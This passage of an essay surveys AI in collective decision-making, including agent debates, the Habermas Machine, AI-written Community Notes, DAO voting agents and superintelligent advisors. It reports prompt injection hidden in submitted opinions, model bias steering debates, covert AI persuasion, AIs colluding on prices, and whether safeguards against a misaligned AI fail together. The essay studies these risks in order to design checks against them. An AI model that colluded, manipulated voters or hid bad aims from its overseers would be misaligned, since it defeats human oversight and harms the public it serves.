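Habermolt also includes a small comparison between a plural system and a single AI. In ten debates, Low and colleagues compared the agents' winning statement with one that a single model wrote after reading all the opinions. Two AI judges assessed which statement better represented each user. Counting only each judge's consistent verdicts, one preferred the agents' statement 62 percent of the time and the other 93 percent. The agents' statements were vague, though, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single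 model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether its statements represented people well. No users took part in the judging, so this is weak evidence that the agents represented them better.

### Drift towards the model's own views

An agent may start a discussion with the position of the person it represents and end with the underlying model's default position. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had agents playing Republicans and Democrats debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They regularly asked each agent to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. They used the ratings of a third agent, told only that it was American, to measure the model's default position.

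The partisan agents moved towards the default position even when the third agent was absent. If the default was close to one party's view, the other party's agent moved more. Two Republican agents talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people who talk among themselves often become more extreme. The researchers then retrained a model to hold different political views, and agents running on it drifted towards those views. This is good evidence that the model caused the drift, and that whoever trains the model could steer the debate without changing any resident's instructions.

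The models in these debates date from the time of GPT-3.5, and their characters were defined by short invented biographies. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) later found a similar but one-sided pattern in several models, including Llama and Gemma. Republican agents gradually moved towards the neutral position, while Democratic and neutral agents hardly moved.

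Drift is hard to tell apart from reasonable compromise. Anthis and colleagues allowed their agents to change position when another agent made a good argument, as a human delegate might. Each group's final budget was closer to the wishes of the people its agents represented than other groups' budgets were, so the agents did not simply abandon their people. But Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote every final budget, and any bias it had would have affected all the groups. A city could record each agent's position before and after a discussion and ask residents to approve any change, though experience with Habermolt suggests that few would reply.

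### One AI mediator among many people

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, takes the opposite approach. People speak for themselves, and one AI system looks for common ground. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include several of its developers, explain how it works:

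1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule such as the Schulze method picks the best.
4. The members rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those and choose between the original winner and the new one.

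Steps 2 and 3 amount to a simulated election, in which the second model acts as a simple representative for each person. According to Tessler and colleagues, this election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed. The model's predictions only produce a shortlist, from which people make the final choice. On Habermolt, by contrast, the agents' rankings decide the result unless a user intervenes.

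*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a modest lead, since indifference would give 50 percent, but the AI took seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the main findings held in a demographically representative sample.

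The machine's first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers. After the criticisms, it tended to give minority views more than their share. Some people would welcome this as protection for those who would otherwise lose every time, while others would see it as a distortion. A city that knew about the problem could adjust the weighting through the voting rule.

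Later critics object to the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's theory, in which people must be free to reason together without consensus as the target. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe's objection also applies to Habermolt, because it too looks for one winning statement. The objection applies less to generative social choice, which returns several statements that may contradict one another.

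People might also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The Habermas Machine's participants had agreed to use it, so they may have approved of it more than the public would.

Participants can hide commands to a model in the opinions they submit. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulates participants who write text designed to make a model amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus. The thesis concludes that reasoning makes models more resistant to such attacks. The danger remains if every resident has an agent but one model writes the final policy, as the Policy Writer did in the study by Anthis and colleagues, because an attacker's agent could send commands to that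 model.

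## Mixed systems already in use

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, is probably the largest plural system in which people and AI work together. Volunteers and, since September 2025, AI programs write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers, but no AI programs, rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A published algorithm uses these ratings to decide which notes everyone sees.

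Li, De and colleagues had proposed this arrangement a few months earlier in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). They argued that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, so who drafted it matters much less. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

### A rule that looks for agreement between opponents

Under a majority vote, whichever political camp had more raters could publish its notes and block the other side's. Community Notes instead estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share its viewpoint, and counts only the rest. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's first name, sets out the method, known as matrix factorisation. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

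μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

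The algorithm receives no information about anyone's politics. It sets all these numbers together so that the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the basic rule is that X publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. The full system adds other models and filters.

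Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (so i_u is 0), and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1. Ignoring the penalties, the best fit matches each camp's average rating:

left average = 0.3 + i_n − f_n

right average = 0.3 + i_n + f_n

| Ratings | Left average | Right average | i_n | f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 raters on the right say "helpful", all 10 on the left say "not helpful" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
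| In each camp, 75 percent say "helpful" and the rest "not helpful" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

The note with 90 percent approval fails and the note with 75 percent succeeds. Adding more raters on the right would not help the first note.

This rule measures acceptance across a political divide, which is different from accuracy because both camps can share a mistake. The published notes seem accurate, at least on some topics. One study found that 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Another found that reposts fell by 46 percent once a post had a note. Both results cover only notes that passed the test, not accurate notes that failed it.

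In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement besides left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. A note that cites a health agency might please people who trust the agency and annoy people who don't, whatever their politics. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also barely divided them on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most on it.

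Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse than the published ones. It is also debatable whether a note should need support from people who distrust institutions, since a stricter rule would leave more false posts uncorrected. Which divisions a note must bridge is a value judgment, and for now one model with a single scale determines the answer for everyone.

### AI writers and a shortage of raters

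AI programs took over much of the writing of Community Notes on X within a year. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street, counts 93 AI-written notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. The Community Notes team built one program, the Community Writer, that produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones in June, according to the team's paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). DiResta (2026) also says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

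The raters are still many independent people, and they still decide which notes are published. But they now spend much of their time judging one organisation's output, and the Community Writer, which X built, strongly influences what they see. It starts from posts that users have flagged, for instance by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. It then predicts which of these posts could get a published note, drafts several notes with two models and filters out the weak ones. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it predicts failure, sometimes after only three ratings.

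The AI writers seem to have mostly added to human notes rather than replaced them. The daily number of published notes rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, and people kept proposing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March. Among posts with a published note in June, 42 percent had notes proposed only by AI and 30 percent only by people.

It is harder to tell whether AI writes better notes. R Street found that X had published 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones, but the two groups chose different posts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with people's notes on the same posts. X published 13.1 percent of the AI's notes and 18.0 percent of the people's. But the AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later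 and collected fewer ratings. The algorithm's penalty pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The AI's notes also led in individual ratings, by about ten percentage points among politically neutral raters and by less among strong partisans, especially those on the right. This is good evidence that a careful AI writer can please opposing raters slightly better than the average volunteer.

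Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that an AI trained to earn helpful ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but not accurate. X has since trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what people previously found helpful. The program checks sources before it submits a note, but if those checks failed, raters without the time to check the sources themselves would have trouble noticing.

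Raters' most common complaint about AI-written notes is that the post didn't need a note. R Street cites a note that correctly explained a meme character's origin, under a post that was only making a joke. People may be better than AI at judging whether a correction is worth making, even in cases where AI would write a better one.

Since February 2026, X has also let people and AI work on the same note. Grok drafts it, and volunteers suggest changes that Grok can accept. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The suggestions improved the notes, most of all when they challenged the draft's main claim. Yet X published these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them. The notes also mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes,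 which may have been harder or less popular.

Ratings are scarce throughout the system. A note generally needs at least ten to be published, and over 70 percent of both AI and human notes in R Street's data were still waiting for a verdict. To stop AI writers from flooding the raters, X limits each account by its hit rate:

(published notes − rejected notes) / all notes

An account with 25 published notes, 5 rejected and 70 undecided has a hit rate of 20 percent and may submit up to 500 notes a day. If 15 are published, 5 rejected and 80 undecided, its hit rate is 10 percent and its daily limit drops to 50.

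So far the limits seem to work. The Community Writer produced 52 percent of published notes but used only 22 percent of all ratings. R Street calculates 304 ratings per published AI note and 908 per published human note. This probably exaggerates the difference, because people can keep rating a popular note after it appears.

But the limits apply to each account separately, while raters have to assess notes from all of them. Twenty accounts at the maximum would submit 10,000 notes a day, which would need at least 100,000 ratings. During R Street's study, volunteers gave about 165,000 ratings a day in total, so a large enough number of notes, even good ones, could still exceed what raters can handle.

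The shortage already affects some groups more than others. X publishes 7.8 percent of Greek notes, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes. The algorithm treats Greek notes normally, but too few people rate them. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that X would publish 11.7 percent of Greek notes if they received as many ratings as others.

### Blocking a note is easier than publishing one

A rule that requires both camps to agree gives each camp something close to a veto. In the earlier example, the note that 75 percent of each camp found helpful scored 0.45, just above the threshold. If 14 percent of the raters on the right decided to reject it whatever it said, the right's average would fall to 0.645, the score would fall to just under 0.4, and the note would disappear. If the camps were equal in size, those raters would make up 7 percent of the total.

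Truong and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations of 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When about 12 percent of raters voted down every note they thought helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The algorithm filters out raters who keep disagreeing with the final verdicts, but these raters were numerous enough to shift the verdicts themselves, so the filter no longer removed them. The simulation used invented raters and only part of X's current defences, so the real threshold may be higher.

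Columbia Journalism Review describes how a Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had won helpful status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though ratings can also change without one. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another one.

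Honest disagreement also blocks notes. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard looked for notes on X posts that spread false claims about the vote. It found notes on 13 posts and reported that 93.1 percent had none, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). If the percentage counts posts, the sample was about 190. eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the unflagged claims included some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted. AI writers had been drafting notes for a year by then, so a lack of drafts is unlikely to fully explain the missing notes. Community Notes performs worst on the most divisive claims, where corrections may also be most useful.

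### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has long shared its quality control between people and software. One of its busiest bots, ClueBot NG, removes vandalism from the English-language edition. It learned to recognize vandalism from edits that volunteers had already classified, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. When a new edit looks enough like vandalism, the bot undoes it within moments. People check other suspicious edits, with or without the help of software, and anyone can reverse the bot's decision. Editors don't vote on most edits. A change stands until a person or bot undoes it, and editors discuss the disputed ones.

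ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as a natural experiment. Without the bot, bad edits took almost twice as long to undo on average. Editors undid a smaller share of edits during the outages, but they eventually undid the bad edits they had missed.

ClueBot NG therefore mainly added speed, which matters because readers see vandalism until someone removes it. The outages also showed that the system could survive the loss of an important part, which a single governor could not do without a backup. Because there were four outages, a coincidence such as a quiet week for vandals is unlikely to explain the result. But the study covers only what happened when the bot stopped and people carried on, and no one has tested how the bot would perform without people.

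Wikipedia's editors have been much less welcoming to AI that writes articles. In August 2025, the English-language edition began letting administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had checked an AI's output, such as references to nonexistent sources. In March 2026, its editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions, including basic copy-editing and translation.

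X lets AI write Community Notes and has people decide which to publish, whereas Wikipedia lets a bot remove text but wants people to write it. The difference makes sense given how each site checks new material. A Community Note is a few sentences long, and nobody outside the programme sees it until several people have approved it. A Wikipedia article can run to thousands of words, and a volunteer may need much longer to check whether its sources support it than an AI needs to write another one.

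### Voting agents in DAOs

DAOs, blockchain organisations whose members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold, have low turnout. Buterin puts the typical figure at 15 to 25 percent, according to *AI Assistants could Transform Governance*. Low turnout gives large holders more power. If members with 20 percent of the tokens vote, someone who owns 11 percent can outvote all the other voters combined. At 80 percent turnout, that person would need the support of members with more than another 29 percent to be sure of winning.

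The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Buterin called token voting inefficient and easy to capture. In February 2026 he proposed personal voting agents that would infer their owners' preferences from what the owners had written and done, vote on routine matters, and ask their owners about important questions when unsure. In a post quoted in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he contrasted this with a system in which "AI becomes the government", which he called dystopian. He expects such a system to produce poor decisions while AI is weak and disaster once AI is strong.

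Personal agents could still recreate much of what Buterin wants to avoid. If most of a DAO's agents run on the same model and fall back on its leanings, the company behind the model could have more influence than any large token holder, and high turnout would make that influence hard to see. Members could reduce this risk by using different models, or by having agents abstain when they have too little information about their owners.

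The agents also need some attention from their owners. If a DAO holds 300 votes a year and an agent asks its owner about 5 percent of them, the owner has 15 questions to answer, which seems manageable. But many owners may not answer, since few Vanguard investors chose a voting policy and few Habermolt users corrected their agents. An agent that gets no answers has to guess, so high turnout among agents would be a poor measure of how many people are taking part.

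A reply titled *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts that turnout is low and power concentrated, but argues that people should vote for themselves, using cryptography to keep their ballots secret. It promotes its own product, BeTrueCore. Its best point is that members sometimes hide their real preferences under social pressure. An agent that learns from a member's public record would copy those insincere votes. Secret ballots would ease that pressure but would not give members more time to read proposals. Buterin has also recommended privacy tools, so a DAO could combine the two ideas by letting an agent prepare a ballot that its owner approves in secret.

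For now, this is mostly a debate about designs. DAOs have more experience with the markets and juries used in Optimism's futarchy contest and Deep Funding, which need attention from a few people at a time.

### An AI minister and AI-assisted consultation

Albania appears to have gone furthest towards a single governing AI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would take charge of public procurement and keep it free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain documents. The decree that gave Diella its new title made Rama responsible for creating and running the AI minister.

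The title is therefore a poor guide to who decides. A person remained legally responsible, and Diella's established work was as an assistant. The announcement did not specify which parts of a procurement decision the software would make or who could overrule it. Until a government settles those points, Diella is better evidence of how politicians present AI than of how well AI governs.

An AI with only a limited role in procurement could still decide who wins a contract. Suppose a city gives price 60 percent of the weight and quality 40 percent. Bid A scores 80 for price and 60 for quality, a total of 72. Bid B scores 70 and 80, a total of 74, and wins. If an AI that assesses quality gives A six more points, A's total rises to 74.4 and it wins. The official who signs the contract may not know that a small change in the AI's assessment decided the result. Whoever controls the AI could therefore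 favour a bidder more discreetly than a corrupt official could.

According to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, the first law written entirely by AI passed in Brazil in 2023. City councillors in Porto Alegre voted for it and learned only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. Formally, this was a plural system in which elected people had the last word, but they might have read the text more carefully if they had known its source. The essay recommends using AI to strengthen many separate decision-makers and opposes using it to automate a central authority.

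Public consultations usually give AI a smaller role. Washington, D.C., for example, has used Deliberation.io, an online platform that uses AI to help sort residents' comments. Sorting helps because a city that receives ten thousand comments may otherwise read only a few of them. Elected politicians and officials still decide how to respond.

Sorting can nevertheless change what officials learn. Suppose a city receives 1,000 comments and reports every theme that at least 50 people raise. Sixty people ask for wheelchair access, 25 of them on buses, 20 in parks and 15 in libraries. If the AI sorts comments by place, it splits these requests among three larger themes, and the report doesn't mention wheelchair access. If it sorts them by need, the report lists wheelchair access as a theme. Both methods read every comment correctly. The city can publish the comments along with the themes so that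 residents who think the AI has overlooked them can check.

### The comparison that is missing

These systems have run for years or handled very large numbers of decisions, but they provide almost no direct evidence on whether a mixture decides better than a single AI. The organisations that run them had no reason to run a rival AI governor alongside the working system and record what it would have decided. ClueBot NG's outages allow a comparison between the mixture and people working without the bot. Li and Bakker compare AI writers with human writers, with the same human raters judging both. Miller and colleagues measure how much an AI writer adds to an existing system. All three comparisons are closer to testing augmentation than to applying the best-member test.

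Researchers could make a better comparison on X, where users already ask Grok whether posts are true. They could randomly sample posts, record Grok's verdict on each and whether a Community Note appeared, and have fact-checkers from different political camps judge the results without knowing which system produced them. They could also ask readers which verdicts they accept.

A single AI would almost certainly cover more posts than Community Notes and answer faster, but it could also wrongly flag more accurate posts. If an AI flagged 90 percent of false posts and 2 percent of accurate ones, then among 190 false posts and 10,000 accurate ones it would flag 171 correctly and 200 wrongly. Going by NewsGuard's count, Community Notes might flag 13 of the false posts and very few of the accurate ones. Which system is better depends on how much harm a missed falsehood does compared with a wrongful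 correction, and on whether people who distrust the AI's owner would believe its corrections.

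## Whether people and weaker AIs still add anything to a superintelligent advisor

People and AIs of similar ability can correct one another's mistakes, but combining them tends to reduce accuracy once the AI is much stronger. The hardest case for plural governance is therefore an AI far better than every other participant on questions of fact. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people, which means a city could not match it by appointing a bigger committee.

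Suppose a superintelligent advisor is right 99.9 percent of the time and each resident is right 70 percent of the time. If each vote is weighted by the log-odds that the voter is right, the advisor's vote counts about as much as eight residents' votes, and a group of eleven residents should overrule the advisor only if at least ten of them disagree with it. If all errors are independent, consulting the eleven residents prevents about one mistake in every 15,000 decisions.

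A thousand residents with independent errors would still be more accurate together than the advisor. But if they all rely on one report that is right 70 percent of the time, their votes together should count as much as one resident's. Even 70 percent is probably too high for the few questions the advisor gets wrong, since those would probably be very hard for everyone else too. On accuracy alone, there is almost no reason to give the others a vote.

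### Facts that only people have

People would still know things that the advisor does not, such as which bus stop floods or how much a family would miss its park. A good advisor would ask them. They could answer without having a vote, although they may be more willing to answer truthfully if they have some control over how the advisor uses their answers.

Margondai and colleagues argue that people working with AI should move towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the system. With a superintelligent advisor, people could still specify what they want, but they would have trouble verifying a plan whose reasoning they could not follow. Some checks need very little intelligence, however. For example, a bot could reject any budget above the spending limit.

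### Authority over goals

Being right does not by itself entitle an advisor to rule, as Estlund argued about human experts. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that people normally give a leader authority conditionally, and can withdraw their support because they are roughly the leader's equals. Nobody would seem qualified to reject a judgment that everyone regards as superintelligent, so people would defer to it blindly. The paper accepts AI summaries of what a public wants as an aid to reflection, but opposes making them binding.

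In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements from political theory and AI safety, and finds that the authority fails four. Rost thinks better institutions could fix two of the failures by stopping the authority's powers from expanding and helping the system cope under stress. The two harder failures are that citizens could not understand the reasons for decisions and that they would live under a power they could not control. Some philosophers count living under such a power as a loss of freedom, even if that power always treats people well.

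Patients accept surgery they do not understand, so requiring people to understand all of an advisor's reasons may be too strict, and a good track record could be enough. But Rost points out that people must still be able to judge that record. A city can count the riders on a new bus line, but it would struggle to tell whether a thirty-year housing plan was the best one available. This difficulty is a strong argument for letting people set the goals and keep the power to dismiss the advisor, though it does not show that people would choose better policies than the advisor.

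### Protection against wrong aims

An AI can be right about every fact and still pursue the wrong goals. Suppose a single governor yields a benefit of 100 if its aims are good, but has a 5 percent chance of bad aims that would cost 10,000. Its expected value is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405

A mixture of people and AIs is slower and less accurate, so it yields only 80. It suffers the same loss of 10,000 if all its safeguards fail together. If that happens with probability *q*, its expected value is

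(1 − q) × 80 − q × 10,000

This is about 30 if *q* is 0.5 percent. If the safeguards fail as often as the governor does, it is −424, which is worse than the governor because the mixture provides 20 points less benefit and no added protection. The mixture beats the governor when *q* is below about 4.8 percent.

Even if the mixture does better than the governor, it isn't justified unless its expected value is positive, which requires *q* to be below 0.8 percent. If people without AI could get a benefit of 20 with no risk of this disaster, the mixture would do better than them only if *q* were below 0.6 percent.

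All these numbers are invented. There is no reliable estimate of how often a superintelligent AI would have bad aims, how much harm it would do, how much benefit a mixture would give up, or how often the mixture's safeguards would fail together. Some plausible changes to the numbers reverse the result. The governor would do better than even a mixture whose safeguards never failed if the chance of bad aims were below 0.2 percent, or if the chance stayed at 5 percent but the loss were below 300.

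The size of the possible loss is a good reason to treat some decisions differently from others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that handing every possible decision to an agent is rational only if its values almost perfectly match one's own, though handing over one kind of decision can be rational without such a close match. People hire financial advisers despite disliking their fees, and a city could let an AI write bus timetables even if the AI slightly favoured one bus maker. The paper also warns that a capable agent has options that people lack, including sophisticated manipulation. An AI that writes timetables could do much more harm than a bad timetable if it can also talk the council into giving it more power.

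The probability that safeguards all fail together depends on what they have in common. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always fail together. Dung and Mai then check seven methods for giving AIs good aims against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three methods that are easy to add to current training are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including that an AI only pretends to have good aims. The analysis is theoretical and tentative, but it gives little support for treating the methods as independent.

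Even moderate correlation between failures matters. If a governor has bad aims 5 percent of the time and a separate safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, the two coincide in 0.5 percent of cases if they are independent and in about 2.5 percent if their correlation is 0.3. That increase lowers the mixture's expected value from 30 to about −170. Rost gives a reason to expect correlation. Courts, elections and audits can normally catch different abuses, but against a superintelligent authority they would all depend on people's ability to understand what it was doing.

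### When one advisor shapes what everyone believes

A vote protects a city from an advisor's bad plan only if the advisor cannot also persuade voters to support it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested current AIs against human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The AIs moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate test, AI increased charity donations by an average of 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

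The AIs' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made an AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at spotting false claims. An advisor with bad aims could therefore persuade people without being truthful.

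Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report a more reassuring result. They gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of the voters, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

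The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, it never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of its users. When the researchers instead paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it, opinions moved about five times as much as they had under covert persuasion on basic income.

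A city's official advisor would be closer to that paid discussion than to the everyday chatbot, because residents would consult it about the questions they were going to vote on. Suppose each of eleven residents has a 70 percent chance of rejecting a harmful plan. If they judge independently, a majority rejects it 92 percent of the time. If the advisor lowers each resident's chance by 21 points, to 49 percent, a majority rejects it only 47 percent of the time. An electorate of 10,000 would almost certainly reject the plan without the advisor, but would do so only about 2 percent of the time with it. Adding voters then makes the safeguard worse, because the advisor has influenced all of them in the same direction.

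The 21-point effect comes from one policy that few people had strong views about, so it may overstate the effect on a familiar local issue. But today's chatbots produced it, and a superintelligent advisor might have a much larger effect.

A city could reduce the danger by having residents record their views before they hear from the advisor, as Berger and colleagues do to keep human and AI judgments separate. It could also limit the length and speed of the advisor's replies, or delay the vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But these measures would also weaken good advice, and an advisor that residents use every day could repeat its arguments.

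Adding more advisors might help people notice a bad argument, but it can also make the advice harder to resist. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who consulted three AIs were three or four percentage points more accurate in two tasks than people who consulted one. Five AIs gave no statistically clear advantage over one. Participants with three advisors described being more strongly influenced, and one said they changed their answer if all three disagreed with it. Deferring to advisors who all agree is sensible if they are independent, but dangerous if they share bad aims.

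*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if only a small group has superintelligent advice, other people may struggle to hold that group accountable. For example, an opposition party with an ordinary chatbot would be a weak check on a mayor with a superintelligent advisor.

### Whether several superintelligent advisors would check one another

If people cannot check a superintelligent advisor, other superintelligent advisors might be able to. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In his design, some AIs compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised AIs carry it out in small steps, and separate systems monitor the work. Drexler thinks the whole system can be trustworthy even if no single AI in it is.

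The obvious danger is collusion, where the AIs secretly cooperate against the people they serve. Drexler argues that this is easiest for a few similar AIs that can communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly. It is harder for many different AIs with opposed tasks and little contact, especially if any one of them can expose the rest. He adds that developers have practical reasons to build the more varied systems anyway, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers.

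An example with invented numbers shows why the number of AIs might matter. Suppose several advisors notice a hidden flaw in a plan. Each gains 10 if they all keep quiet and 3 if it reveals the flaw itself, but nothing if it keeps quiet and another reveals it. If an advisor thinks each of the others will independently keep quiet with probability *s*, and there are *n* advisors in total, it can expect

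10 × sⁿ⁻¹

from keeping quiet. With two advisors, this is more than 3 if *s* is above 30 percent. With twenty, *s* has to be above about 94 percent.

Critics reply that superintelligent AIs might well be that sure of one another. They could predict one another's reasoning far better than people could, and if they all gain from cooperating, they have a strong reason to find a way that the designers did not foresee. Drexler considers it a mistake to assume that capable AIs will inevitably collude, and he is right that intelligence alone does not make collusion certain. But his conditions do not guarantee that AIs won't collude, as the critics point out. Whether they would depends on how well they could predict one another and whether developers could really give them opposed aims, and nobody can yet measure either.

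Experiments with current models give Drexler some support. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. Models that value long-term profit can collude without an agreement, by keeping prices high and avoiding a price war.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
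| One patient model and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |

Differences in aims and information weakened collusion. Having four or five sellers also weakened it, though three sellers raised prices more than two did. A difference in ability did little to weaken collusion, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. This suggests that a weaker AI may be poorly suited to watching a superintelligent one, unless the two also have different aims or information.

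Communication can make collusion easier. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI sellers were able to message each other and fixed prices without being told to cooperate. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar case from the testing company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in a simulated business. These cases show that AIs may try to collude, but not that they could sustain a more ambitious deception such as hiding a dangerous plan from a city, which is much harder than fixing prices.

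### When advisors share the same flaw

If training has given all the advisors the same bad aims, each will recommend the same harmful plan without colluding. Drexler's limits on communication would not prevent this.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show mathematically why differences between advisors matter. They imagine a doctor consulting several medical AIs, each of which aims to help patients recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. A weighted mix of the AIs' goals can then match the doctor's goal, because the preferences for different drugs cancel out. If the match is within an error of ε, and the doctor tests every AI and picks the most useful one, the doctor ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI.

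The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the doctor were doing worse than that. Any of the AIs could then get the doctor to use it by offering the advice a perfectly aligned AI would give. Because the doctor's goal is nearly a mix of the AIs' goals, a large enough gain for the doctor must also be a gain for at least one AI. That AI would have a reason to switch to the aligned advice, so the original situation could not have been stable.

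But if all the AIs favour expensive drugs, no mix of their goals removes that preference. The theorem also assumes that each AI acts for itself and that the doctor can work out how useful each one is. Residents might be unable to do that with superintelligent advisors. The doctor also has a single goal, while a city's residents have conflicting ones.

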